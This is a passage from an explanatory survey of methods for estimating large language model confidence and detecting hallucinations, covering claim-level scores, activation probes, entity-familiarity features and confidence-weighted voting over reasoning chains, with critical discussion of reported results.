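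The models were Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 2, because RAGTruth has human labels for only a fixed set of old models. The results may not hold for newer models. Anyone who wants to use a confidence score would be wise to test it on their own task first.

### Scores for single claims

A single confidence score for a long answer doesn't show which sentence to check. A biography may have nine correct statements and one invented date. Sampling also works less well for long answers, since two sampled biographies may cover different events, and a claim's absence from one doesn't mean they conflict.

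Vashurin and colleagues asked chat models to write short biographies of famous people, then had GPT-4 split the biographies into claims and mark each claim as supported or not. On samples that people also checked, GPT-4's labels were 98% accurate in English and 89% in Arabic, Russian and Chinese. With Mistral 7B in English, the product of a claim's token probabilities detected unsupported claims with an AUROC of 0.65.

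Claim-conditioned probability reached 0.74. It compares a token only with alternatives that would change the truth of the claim. Suppose a model writing a biography continues "She was born in" with "1931", after assigning probabilities of 0.3 to "1931", 0.1 to "1932" and 0.6 to "Paris". The plain probability of "1931" is low mainly because the model might have mentioned the place first. Among the options that give a year, "1931" has 0.3 out of 0.4, or 0.75, which is a better measure of the model's confidence in the date.

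In the other tests, claim-conditioned probability had AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.73. It was the best score in most of them, though P(True) matched it in Chinese. Even with an AUROC of 0.74, a score would put roughly one in four random pairs of supported and unsupported claims in the wrong order.

Abbasli and colleagues' method doesn't need token probabilities. It can combine how often a claim occurs in other sampled answers with a direct check of the claim by a model:

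confidence = α × share of samples with the claim + (1 − α) × verification score

If four of five samples include the claim, the verification score is 0.5, and α is 0.6, then the confidence is 0.68. The researchers chose α for each model using separate data where they could. With DeepSeek-R1, they found that extracting claims from the whole reasoning chain added many intermediate statements with poorly calibrated scores, so they recommend using only the final answer.

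They report that the method fails on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around misconceptions and false premises. With GPT-4o, the method's calibration error was 0.412, compared with 0.118 for rescaled token probabilities. They attribute this to GPT-4o confidently making false claims.

Their table casts doubt on that explanation. It gives an area of 0.002 under the curve of error rate against coverage. An area that small would allow at most about 7% of the answers to be wrong, even if the method ranked them perfectly. A calibration error of 0.412 would have to come mostly from too little confidence in correct answers. Unless one of the numbers is a mistake, this test is poor evidence about confident errors.

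### Errors a model repeats with confidence

Other papers give better evidence that confident errors are a problem. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that a wrong answer gets a semantic entropy of zero if the model repeats it in every sample. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that most current scores have the same problem, because they measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent.

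Chauhan (2026), in *DECK*, sorts wrong answers by whether the model repeats them and whether it gives them a high probability. Chauhan also considers a language model that acts as a judge of the answer. The table lists the methods that should be able to catch each kind of error:

| | Answers vary between samples | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|
| High token probability | Agreement among samples, judge | Judge only |
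| Low token probability | All three | Token probabilities, judge |

A popular misconception would typically be in the top right cell. The judge helps there only if it hasn't learned the same misconception. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for errors that vary between samples, which they call confabulations. Chauhan notes that they did not address misconceptions and reasoning failures.

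Chauhan tested 15 scores with three models, using 500 questions from each of four datasets. These are the AUROCs of the best score of each kind for two of the models. PopQA asks about people and things of varying popularity. The SelfAware questions have no known answer, so they test whether a model declines to answer.

| Questions and model | Agreement | Token probabilities | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
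| TriviaQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA, GPT-4o | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| PopQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| PopQA, GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| SelfAware, Llama 3 8B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SelfAware, GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

These numbers are slightly optimistic because Chauhan chose the best score in each family using the test questions themselves. On TriviaQA, all three methods were worse at catching GPT-4o's errors than Llama's, but on PopQA, agreement and token probabilities worked better for GPT-4o. Chauhan takes the TriviaQA result as a sign that a larger share of a stronger model's errors are confident and repeated. The PopQA results show that this isn't a general rule, but it makes sense for well-known trivia, where the easy gaps in knowledge disappear first.

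None of the scores worked well on SelfAware because the models often invented an answer and repeated it with high confidence, leaving little variation to measure. Chauhan recommends screening out such questions before the model answers, which requires a way to recognise them.

Comparing answers from different models can help flag errors if the models make different mistakes. Hamidieh and colleagues looked at the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent with itself. Within this group, the wrong answers still differed more from other models' answers than the right ones did. Previous methods compared models only when a model's own answers disagreed, so they would have missed these cases.

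Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than self-agreement on each of ten tasks, with the same number of samples for both scores. The largest gain was 0.15, on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. With Mistral 7B as the target model, total uncertainty had a mean AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the best of the other scores. It also improved results for larger commercial models on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though 0.58 is still not much better than guessing.

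The practical benefit is smaller than one would expect from the AUROCs. On TriviaQA, when the system withheld the most doubtful 20% of answers, 70.2% of the remaining answers were correct with total uncertainty and 69.0% with self-agreement. When the system withheld only 10%, total uncertainty was better than self-agreement on four of the ten tasks, worse on four and level on two. Total uncertainty was more useful at stricter thresholds, and it had a better area under the curve of error rate against coverage on all ten tasks.

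MIT News reports that measuring total uncertainty often takes fewer queries than measuring self-agreement. But it also requires access to several comparable models. Hamidieh and colleagues found that models from different companies worked best, and warn that models with similar training data may share errors. If every model outputs the same wrong answer, such as "Sydney", the total uncertainty is zero.

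### Questions with several right answers

Agreement can also be low when the answers are good, because a question may have more than one right answer, as with the desert animals. The same is true of sequence probability. If a model spreads its probability evenly over *N* good answers, the surprise of each is ln *N*, which is 2.3 for ten animals.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain why agreement works so well on ordinary benchmarks. When only one answer is right, a model that spreads its probability widely can't have put much on that answer, so high entropy guarantees a poor prediction. Low entropy makes a good prediction likely only if the model is accurate on average and therefore makes few confident errors.

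Even the first guarantee fails when a question has several right answers. One of Tomov and colleagues' questions asks for an essential component of the fire triangle, and heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. A model that gives each about a third of its probability has an entropy of 1.1, the same as a model split evenly between three wrong answers to a question about diabetes. They prove that no formula based only on the model's predicted probabilities can distinguish such cases.

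Their proof also applies to comparisons between models. If three models are asked for a component of the fire triangle and each always gives a different one, they disagree as much as possible even though all three are right. The same problem affects *CoE* (2026), which adds the average semantic entropy of several models to a measure of how far each model is from the group's average. If two models are certain of different answers, the entropy part is 0 and the disagreement part is ln 2, or about 0.69, whether one answer is right or both are.

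To test this, Tomov and colleagues estimated how often each correct answer should come up by counting how often it appears with the subject in text. They report that agreement scores, comparisons between models, and methods that read internal activations all fell to near-random performance.

That result is less alarming than it first appears, because they measure error as distance from target proportions. For a princess in *Frozen*, the counts give Elsa 67% and Anna 33%. A model that answers "Elsa" 99% of the time is practically always right, but its distance from those proportions is 0.89 on their measure, even though its entropy is only 0.06. A confidence score that rates this model's answer as reliable would therefore count as a failure, although the proportions wouldn't matter to someone who only wants a correct answer.

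Goloburda and colleagues accepted any right answer, as such a reader would want. Semantic entropy scored 0.59 on questions with one right answer and 0.43 on those with several, which is a substantial drop but still far from random.

Vague questions cause the reverse error. In Goloburda and colleagues' tests, the models' responses almost never requested clarification and consistently followed one interpretation, so the scores showed less uncertainty than they did for ordinary wrong answers. A single threshold can't correct both errors, because loosening it to accept more responses to questions with several answers would also accept more responses to vague questions.

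Hamidieh and colleagues found that the epistemic part of total uncertainty worked best when the models tended to get the same questions right, as in translation, and poorly on news summaries, which have many acceptable versions. A system could ask for clarification or accept several answers, depending on the type of question, but it would first need a reliable way to classify questions.

### Answer length and faulty grading

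Some of the measured success of confidence scores may come from answer length. Sequence probability falls with every added token, so longer answers look less certain. Automatic grading can have the same bias. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) reports that ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap with a reference answer, favours shorter answers. A confidence score can then appear to detect errors when both it and the grade depend on length.

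The paper tested this by using length alone as the confidence score. Length was competitive when answers were graded by word overlap or a numerical comparison of meanings, but came last when a language model graded them. Human annotators also agreed more with the language model than with the other grading methods, so the paper recommends grading with a language model.

Word overlap can also be high between answers with opposite meanings, such as "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is not safe." Vashurin and colleagues therefore mainly used trained models to compare answers. On summaries, one score based on token probabilities did far better than the others when ROUGE-L was the grader but did poorly when a trained model was, so the choice of grader can determine which method appears best.

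Longer answers can also actually be worse. On RAGTruth, Agnimo and colleagues found hallucinations in 27% of the shortest fifth of Llama 2 13B's answers and 85% of the longest fifth. Token count predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.75, better than any of the confidence scores. Length is therefore a useful warning sign, but among answers of similar length, token count performed close to chance.

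Sequence probability did better than that on Mistral, with AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75 within the five length groups. It was near or below chance on both Llama models. Length therefore doesn't explain every result, but a benchmark should include it as a baseline.

A language model can also grade answers wrongly. Agnimo and colleagues repeated the grading of their three factual tasks with a different model. The second grader found fewer hallucinations in long answers, but the confidence scores ranked much the same. This makes it less likely that one grader's biases produced the rankings, though both graders could share some errors.

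### Which scores fail together

Combining scores helps only if they miss different errors. Agnimo and colleagues found that sequence probability, claim-conditioned probability and a score that adjusts sequence probability for disagreement between samples ranked answers in much the same order, with correlations of at least 0.78. The extra samples needed for the last score may therefore add little to sequence probability alone. A score based on contradictions between sampled answers correlated only weakly with these three, so it is a better candidate for combining with them, but the researchers didn't test whether doing so improves detection.

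Chauhan measured overlap more directly, as the share of wrong answers that exactly one of two flags catches. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on TriviaQA, this was 21% for agreement and token probabilities, 50% for agreement and the judge, and 57% for token probabilities and the judge. If two flags each catch 60% of the errors, an alert from either one catches 85% when they differ on 50% of the errors, but only 62% when they differ on 4%. The combined flag also includes the false alarms from both, which this measure doesn't count.

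On the unanswerable questions, agreement and the judge differed on only 4% of GPT-4o's errors, so combining them would have gained almost nothing. The judge also complemented token probabilities poorly on some ordinary questions. With GPT-4o on TriviaQA, the judge differed from token probabilities on 20% of errors, compared with 31% for agreement.

Verbalised confidence doesn't always fail when the other scores do, even though it comes from the same model and would be expected to share that model's misconceptions. Goloburda and colleagues found that it was the best method for Qwen 2.5 14B and Llama 3.3 70B when the test included vague questions, which the agreement scores handled badly. On questions with several right answers, it remained competitive for GPT-4.1, but its performance fell sharply for Llama 3.3 70B.

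## Evidence from inside the network

All the benchmark scores above come from a model's outputs. The network also produces thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it computes each token, and these might differ between a fact the model has learned and a guess. Some researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to predict errors from the activations. Others change the activations and check whether the model's behaviour changes too.

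### How a probe works

To build a probe, researchers ask a model several thousand questions and save its hidden state at one layer and one token of each answer. They mark each answer right or wrong and fit a linear classifier to the saved hidden states:

probability of an error = σ(w · h + b)

Here *h* is the hidden state, *w* contains one weight for each number in *h*, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. If a hidden state had only two numbers, 1.2 and −0.5, and the fitted weights were 2 and 1 with a constant of −1, the total would be 2.4 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.9. Since σ(0.9) is 0.71, the probe would give this answer a 71% chance of being wrong. Relative Mahalanobis distance also uses hidden states, but it doesn't require answers marked right or wrong.

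The researchers then test the probe on new answers. A careful test also includes a different task, because a probe can score well on answers of the same kind by detecting the type of answer instead of whether it is wrong. Suppose a test has 100 citations, 80 of them invented, and 100 dates, 10 of them wrong. A probe that only detects whether the text is a citation would have an AUROC of 0.85, although it can't tell real citations from invented ones. It would be useless on a set without citations.

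Even a probe that works on many tasks shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it to generate text. To test that, researchers have to change the information in the activations and see whether the output changes.

Alain and Bengio described probing classifiers in 2017. Azaria and Mitchell used them in 2023 to predict whether statements were true, and Marks and Tegmark then used linear probes to look for directions in the hidden states that relate to truth. Orgad and colleagues found that information about truthfulness is concentrated in a few tokens, such as those of the exact answer. Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy. These probes avoid the extra computation of sampling but detect errors somewhat less well. Most of this work used short answers with one claim each.

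### Invented names in long answers

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, built probes that look for invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, in answers several paragraphs long. They chose entities because each one occupies specific tokens, so a probe can flag it as soon as the model writes it, while a claim may not be complete until the end of the sentence.

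The study used over 20,000 prompts that call for long factual answers, including requests for biographies, details of court cases and references. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity in the models' answers and labelled it as supported or not. Entities with too little evidence either way counted as hallucinated.

The probe scores every token, and the score of an entity is the highest score among its tokens. This helps with a phrase like "born in 2002", where perhaps only the last digits are wrong. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

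| Test set | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| MATH (worked maths problems) | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

A LoRA probe adds small trainable adjustments to the model's own layers. Training may have created some of the information the probe detects, so its higher scores are weaker evidence about what the original network contains. The adjustments can also change what the model writes. When training penalized such changes, a LoRA probe on Llama 3.1 8B still had an AUROC of 0.89, and the model's general answers were about as good as before. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) leaves the model unchanged and uses a more flexible classifier,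 on the grounds that linear probes capture only shallow local patterns.

The linear probe didn't score highest in every comparison. With Llama 3.1 8B, token entropy was better on TriviaQA (0.94 against 0.92), and semantic entropy was slightly better on MATH (0.852 against 0.845). The probe's clear advantage is on long answers.

Errors in the labels make these numbers harder to interpret. To check the labels, the team inserted known errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The labelling system caught 81% of the errors but also marked 16% of the unchanged entities. If such mistakes were random, even a perfect detector of false entities would have an AUROC of at most about 0.82 against these labels, which it would reach if half the entities were false.

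The probes score higher than that on the long answers. Either the labels are more accurate on real answers than on the altered passages, or the probes have partly learned to predict the labelling system's mistakes. The probes might, for example, flag real but obscure people whom a web search doesn't find. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them, which doesn't show which explanation is right.

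The LoRA probe flagged 72% of the hallucinated entities in Llama 3.3 70B's LongFact answers, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the supported ones. At those rates, if 100 of 1,000 entities were hallucinated, the probe would flag 72 of them correctly and 90 supported entities by mistake.

Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop the model mid-answer and replace the answer with "I don't know". On SimpleQA's hard factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. A stricter threshold raised the accuracy of the remaining answers, but reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers. The researchers call this impractical for real use.

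### How far probes transfer

The medical and maths questions test transfer because the team trained no probe on either. The training data included TriviaQA questions, so that result isn't evidence of transfer. The medical result is strong, but long medical answers contain many of the same kinds of entity as the training data. MATH is a more distant task, with no invented names to find. Each MATH solution's score is its highest token score, which tends to rise with length, so part of the result could come from longer solutions being wrong more often.

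Linear probes transfer better from long answers to short ones than the other way around. On TriviaQA, probes trained only on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of probes trained on short answers when both were tested on short answers. When tested on long answers, probes trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind those trained on long ones, however many examples they had. This is inconvenient because short answers are much cheaper to label.

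Most surprisingly, the probes transfer between models. Obeso and colleagues fed each of five models the other four models' answers and applied the receiving model's own probe. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the same probe's AUROC on its own model's text.

A probe on Gemma has no access to what happened inside Llama while Llama wrote the text. It has to rely on the text itself or on how Gemma processes it, much like a second model used as a judge. Larger models made better detectors, and every detector did better on text from smaller models, as one would expect if detection depends on how much the reading model has learned about the subject. The probes on larger models also had more trainable parameters, which may explain some of the difference. A probe can therefore succeed without detecting an internal sign that the writing model is guessing.

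### Errors that come from the prompt

A model can also be confidently wrong because of something in its prompt. Many products add retrieved documents to the question, and these may contain mistakes. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) tested this with Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Fanar 1 9B, a model that specialises in Arabic. They used GPT-4.1 mini to write plausible passages that pointed to a wrong answer for 3,000 questions. They then compared 15 answers to each question under three conditions: no passage, a correct passage and a misleading one.

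They measured uncertainty from the logits, the raw scores that go into softmax. For the *K* highest logits *a*, the epistemic uncertainty of a token is

K / Σ (aₖ + 1)

so higher scores mean less uncertainty. One example asks Qwen for the president of the United States. With no passage, Qwen answers "Joe Biden", which was correct when its training ended. When the prompt states that "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election, Qwen names him. A prompt that only tells it to think about who won leads it to say that it doesn't know. Applied to the five logits that the paper prints for each case, the formula gives 0.045 with no passage, 0.033 with the false one and 0.051 with the neutral prompt. The false answer therefore has the lowest uncertainty.

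The same thing happened on the larger question sets. The team picked out questions that a model mostly answered correctly without a passage but mostly got wrong when given a misleading one. For all three models, uncertainty was usually low when the answers were wrong.

This result calls for caution for two reasons. The comparison uses only the most confident tokens of each answer, so other tokens may have become less certain. Zhou and colleagues also explain in the extended version of the paper that the prompt for adding passages told the models to answer strictly from the supplied sources. A model that repeats a false passage is then following its instructions, and its low uncertainty may correctly indicate that the answer matches the passage. The practical danger remains, because a user who sees high confidence will probably assume the answer is true.

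The team also trained probes on ordinary questions and compared different choices of token. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the three models:

| Question set | Average log-probability | Probe on one token chosen by uncertainty | Probe on the last token | Probe on several averaged tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
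| Maths | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that averaging the hidden states of selected tokens works best, but across all nine combinations of model and question set, this method scores 0.768, the same as using only the last token. On TriviaQA, neither method is much better than the average log-probability, which needs no training.

The gain on TruthfulQA is more interesting because that set is built around misconceptions, which scores based on agreement tend to miss. A probe might achieve some of that gain by learning which questions look like traps. The abstract also says that the probes capture the effects of misleading passages, but the paper reports no probe scores for answers written with such passages, so it is unknown whether a probe would have flagged "Oliver Trump".

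### Where the signal can be read

No single layer is best for every probe. Obeso and colleagues placed their probe 95% of the way through the network. Zhou and colleagues usually got their best results from the middle layers, and say they have no principled way to choose a layer.

Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, distinguish four places to measure uncertainty: the update from each component of the network (an attention head or a feed-forward block), the hidden state that these updates add up to, the token probabilities that the last layer computes from the hidden state, and how often each meaning comes up in sampled answers, which those probabilities determine.

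Every step discards some information. For example, the network normalises the hidden state before it computes the probabilities, so doubling every number in the hidden state wouldn't change the probabilities. In principle, one could use the hidden state to calculate anything that one can calculate from the probabilities, but the reverse isn't true. This ordering explains only how much is left to measure at each stage, not in which layer uncertainty arises.

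To find out how much the lost information matters, the researchers trained the same type of classifier to predict correct answers at every stage. They started with the meanings of 20 sampled answers and added the other measurements one at a time. These are the AUROCs for the chat versions of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B:

| Measurements available | TriviaQA, Qwen | TriviaQA, Llama | PopQA, Qwen | PopQA, Llama |
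|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of sampled answers | 0.871 | 0.882 | 0.922 | 0.893 |
| With token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.899 |
| With hidden states | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.965 | 0.907 |
| With component updates | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.913 |

Access to the inside of the network helped only a little. The gains were much smaller than the gap between probes and semantic entropy on long answers in Obeso and colleagues' tests. Long answers are harder to compare across samples, which may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that Obeso and colleagues compared a trained classifier with formulas that involve no training, so some of the probe's advantage may come from labelled examples rather than from access to the network's internals.

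The hidden states helped most with confident errors, which are the ones that output scores miss. Liang and colleagues also isolated a part of the hidden state that has little influence on the token probabilities. A probe could predict correctness from that part alone, but adding it to the rest of the hidden state barely improved the prediction. At least for these models and questions, there is little sign that the hidden states hold much information about errors that never reaches the output.

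### Features that respond to familiar names

Probes can't show whether a model uses the information they detect, so other researchers intervene in the network. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that distinguish names a model has facts about from other names. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very large set. Each direction, or feature, often corresponds to one recognisable concept.

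The team asked Gemma 2, an open model from Google, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each feature, they then computed

separation = share of known entities that activate it − share of unknown entities that activate it

and the reverse for features that respond to unknown names. A feature that is active on 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would have a separation of 0.85. To find general features, they ranked each one by its worst separation across the four types of entity.

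The best features worked for all four types. One is active on "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while another is active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine". In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, separation rose through the early layers and levelled off around layer 9. The team found similar features in the 9-billion-parameter version and in Llama 3.1 8B.

They then added one of these directions to the hidden state at the name and at the end of the question, or removed it from the model's weights altogether. This is what happened when they asked the small Gemma chat model 100 questions about unknown entities:

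| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Add the unknown-name direction | The model declines nearly every question |
| Remove the unknown-name direction | The model declines far less often |
| Add the known-name direction | The model declines slightly less often |

The model also declined to answer a question about a well-known basketball player when the team added the unknown-name direction, and it made up facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, when they added the known-name direction. For comparison, the team added random features at the same strength.

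These results are good evidence that the features influence whether the model declines to answer. But the added direction was about twice as large as the hidden state, so the experiment shows what a feature can do at an extreme level. The effects were also weaker in the two larger models.

Attention heads, the components that copy information from one token to another, are part of the mechanism. Some of them move facts about a name to the place where the answer begins. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones, and adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention even to a known name. The direction may therefore hinder the recall of facts as well as encourage a refusal.

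### A refusal that familiar names switch off

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replied that it couldn't find a record of him. When they presented the same name in plain text to continue, rather than as a conversation, it wrote that he plays pickleball. Next-token training rewards plausible guesses, and the later training as an assistant suppresses them.

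Refusal seems to be the default. A group of "can't answer" features activates whenever the prompt is formatted as a conversation with the assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen this group. A name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which inhibit the refusal and let the model answer "Basketball".

The team tested this account by changing the features. When they activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they inhibited these features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes responded with words that suggest uncertainty. But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan, which their account didn't predict. The interventions also had to be quite strong, and the team concluded that they had found only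 part of the mechanism.

One error that the model made without intervention fits this account well. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan. When the researchers strongly inhibited these features, the model eventually declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when they asked for a paper by a less famous researcher.

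These features strongly influenced Gemma's refusals but had only a weak effect on what it said about its own knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues asked the model whether it was sure it knew a given player, film, city or song, and compared the scores for "Yes" and "No". The model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown entities. Adding the unknown-name direction to questions about known entities moved the scores slightly towards "No", and adding the known-name direction to questions about unknown ones moved them slightly further towards "Yes".

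### Familiarity as a distribution check

These features may come closest to an internal test of whether something was in the training corpus. Ferrando and colleagues tried them on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were active more often on these titles, and the known-name features less often. Some of the titles may still have appeared in the training data, because new songs often reuse old titles or common phrases.

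The researchers selected the features by whether the model could recall facts, so the features measure presence in the corpus only indirectly. A name that the corpus mentions once would probably count as unknown. This makes the features better than a corpus search for detecting errors, because a search would find the name but not show whether the model had learned anything about it. One could measure the difference in a model with a public corpus, such as OLMo, by comparing the features' activity with the number of times each name occurs.

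The bigger problem is that the model's errors are usually in facts about a person or thing, and a familiar name doesn't show that the model has learned those facts. Karpathy's name is familiar, but the model may not have learned which papers he wrote. Kandpal and colleagues' counts had the same limitation when they covered only a question's subject.

False statements can also connect real things, as in "Barack Obama was born in Kenya", where both names are familiar. Obeso and colleagues call such errors the main limitation of detecting hallucinations by entity, although their labelling system sometimes marked a whole phrase when no single entity was at fault.

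Checking whether a model recognizes a name can also produce false alarms. If a user supplies a report about a new employee and asks when she joined the company, the model can answer correctly even though her name appears in no training document. A flag based only on the name would mark that answer as unreliable.

A feature that responds to the question as a whole would be more useful. Ferrando and colleagues searched for one at the end of the prompt, just before the answer begins, using only questions that the model had tried to answer. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, the best feature distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature is active on passages about undisclosed or unknown information, such as the cause of a fire that is still under investigation.

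## Experiments that select or stop reasoning chains by confidence

A confidence score can also be useful before a model has finished answering. Because sampling is random, two reasoning chains for the same maths problem may reach different answers. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, samples many chains and returns the most common final answer.

If a problem has only two possible answers and each chain has a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote needs about 40 chains to be right 90% of the time. If each correct chain counted twice as much as each wrong one, five chains would be enough.

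Generating those extra chains takes considerable computation. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Think with Confidence* that voting among 512 chains raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 68% to about 82% on AIME 2025, a school maths competition. They counted 277 million tokens for 30 problems. Voting also fails whenever the most common answer is wrong, and adding more chains only makes that answer win more reliably. A score that separated good chains from bad ones could help with both problems.

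### Giving confident chains more weight

The simplest approach is to let every chain finish and weight its vote by its confidence. Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, did this with several scores, including P(True), where the model rates its own finished chain. They turn the scores *c* into weights with a softmax:

weight of chain i = exp(cᵢ / T) / Σ exp(cⱼ / T)

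*T* sets how strongly the scores affect the weights. If two chains score 0.9 and 0.8, the first gets 1.1 times the weight of the second when *T* is 1, and 7.4 times when *T* is 0.05. The team tuned *T* for each model on a tenth of the questions.

Across nine models and four sets of reasoning questions, ten chains weighted by P(True) were as accurate as 18.6 chains with equal votes, a saving of 46%. Rating a chain adds only about 20 tokens. (When a separate model has to rate every chain, the cost is higher. Petullo, George and colleagues (2026), in *VecCISC*, cut total token use by 47% without losing accuracy by grouping similar chains.)

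The best-calibrated score was the least useful one:

| Score | Calibration error after rescaling | Correct chain outscores wrong one | Chains saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Length-adjusted sequence probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The third column compares only chains that answer the same question, as a vote does. Suppose a model gets easy questions right 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time, and its confidence score is 0.95 for every answer to an easy question and 0.05 for every answer to a hard one. The score is perfectly calibrated and would help a reader spot unreliable answers. But all the chains for any one question get the same weight, so the vote has the same result as it would without the score. A high AUROC on a benchmark that mixes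 questions is therefore weak evidence that a score can be used to choose between chains for the same question.

### Ending a chain once its answer has settled

A confidence score can also save tokens within a single chain, since models often keep writing after reaching their final answer. *Settle* (2026) estimates the possible savings by having Qwen3-4B answer at various points along 500 chains on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. In 87.8% of the chains, the answer became correct, typically about a fifth of the way through, and stayed correct at every later check. Stopping at that point would have cut the tokens by 59% and raised accuracy from 85.6% to 94.4%.

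No real system could use that rule, because it requires knowing the correct answer. Most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from chains that would otherwise have hit the token limit. With a limit of 16,000 tokens instead of 8,000, accuracy rose only from 94.0% to 95.4%. Continuing a chain can also do harm if the model abandons a correct answer. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measures this as the share of attempts after a correct one in the same chain that are wrong, so one wrong answer in four later attempts would give 25%.

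A method that stops reasoning early needs a signal that the answer has settled. One method, DEER, watches for words such as "wait", prompts the model for a trial answer when one appears, and stops if the average confidence over the answer's tokens is high enough. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes this method, along with others that use a probe or the entropy of the trial answer. A variant that uses less compute doesn't need a full trial answer. It inserts the marker that ends the model's reasoning, measures the entropy of the next token, and stops once that entropy stabilises. *Entropy After &lt;/Think&gt; for reasoning model early exiting* (2025) reports that entropy measured inside the reasoning is much noisier and has no clear relationship with accuracy.

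In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), a probe predicted the model's answer from its activations while it was still reasoning. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, stopping the reasoning when the probe was 95% confident saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. For one question about the term "New World Order", the probe was very confident from the first step, although the model then wrote that it needed to recall the term. The savings may well be smaller on problems where the model has to work out the answer.

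Any such rule should also beat a baseline that doesn't use confidence. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) tests a probe against such a baseline, which stops every chain after a fixed number of intermediate answers.

### How DeepConf works

Fu and colleagues' method, DeepConf, selects chains and also stops them. It stops a chain when the chain's confidence is low and discards its answer, unlike an early exit, which keeps the answer.

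It starts with a confidence for each token, computed from the *k* most probable candidates at that position:

token confidence = −(1/k) × Σ log p

A *higher* score means more confidence, which can be confusing because of the minus sign. When a model gives one token nearly all the probability, the other candidates have tiny probabilities, whose logarithms are large negative numbers. The minus sign turns these into a high score. With *k* = 3, candidates with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a token confidence of 3.08, while probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.11. Like entropy, the score doesn't depend on which token the software picks.

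Averaging this measure over the whole chain gives a score called self-certainty. Fu and colleagues argue that a long average can hide a local breakdown in reasoning, so they average over a sliding window, typically of 2,048 tokens. A chain's score is either its lowest window average or the average of its final window. The lowest average is meant to catch the point where the reasoning goes wrong, while the final window covers the steps that lead directly to the answer.

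The software then weights each chain's vote by its score, usually after discarding the lowest-scoring chains. Suppose five chains finish with these invented scores:

| Chain | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | 16.1 |
| 2 | 204 | 14.9 |
| 3 | 204 | 15.2 |
| 4 | 210 | 18.3 |
| 5 | 210 | 17.9 |

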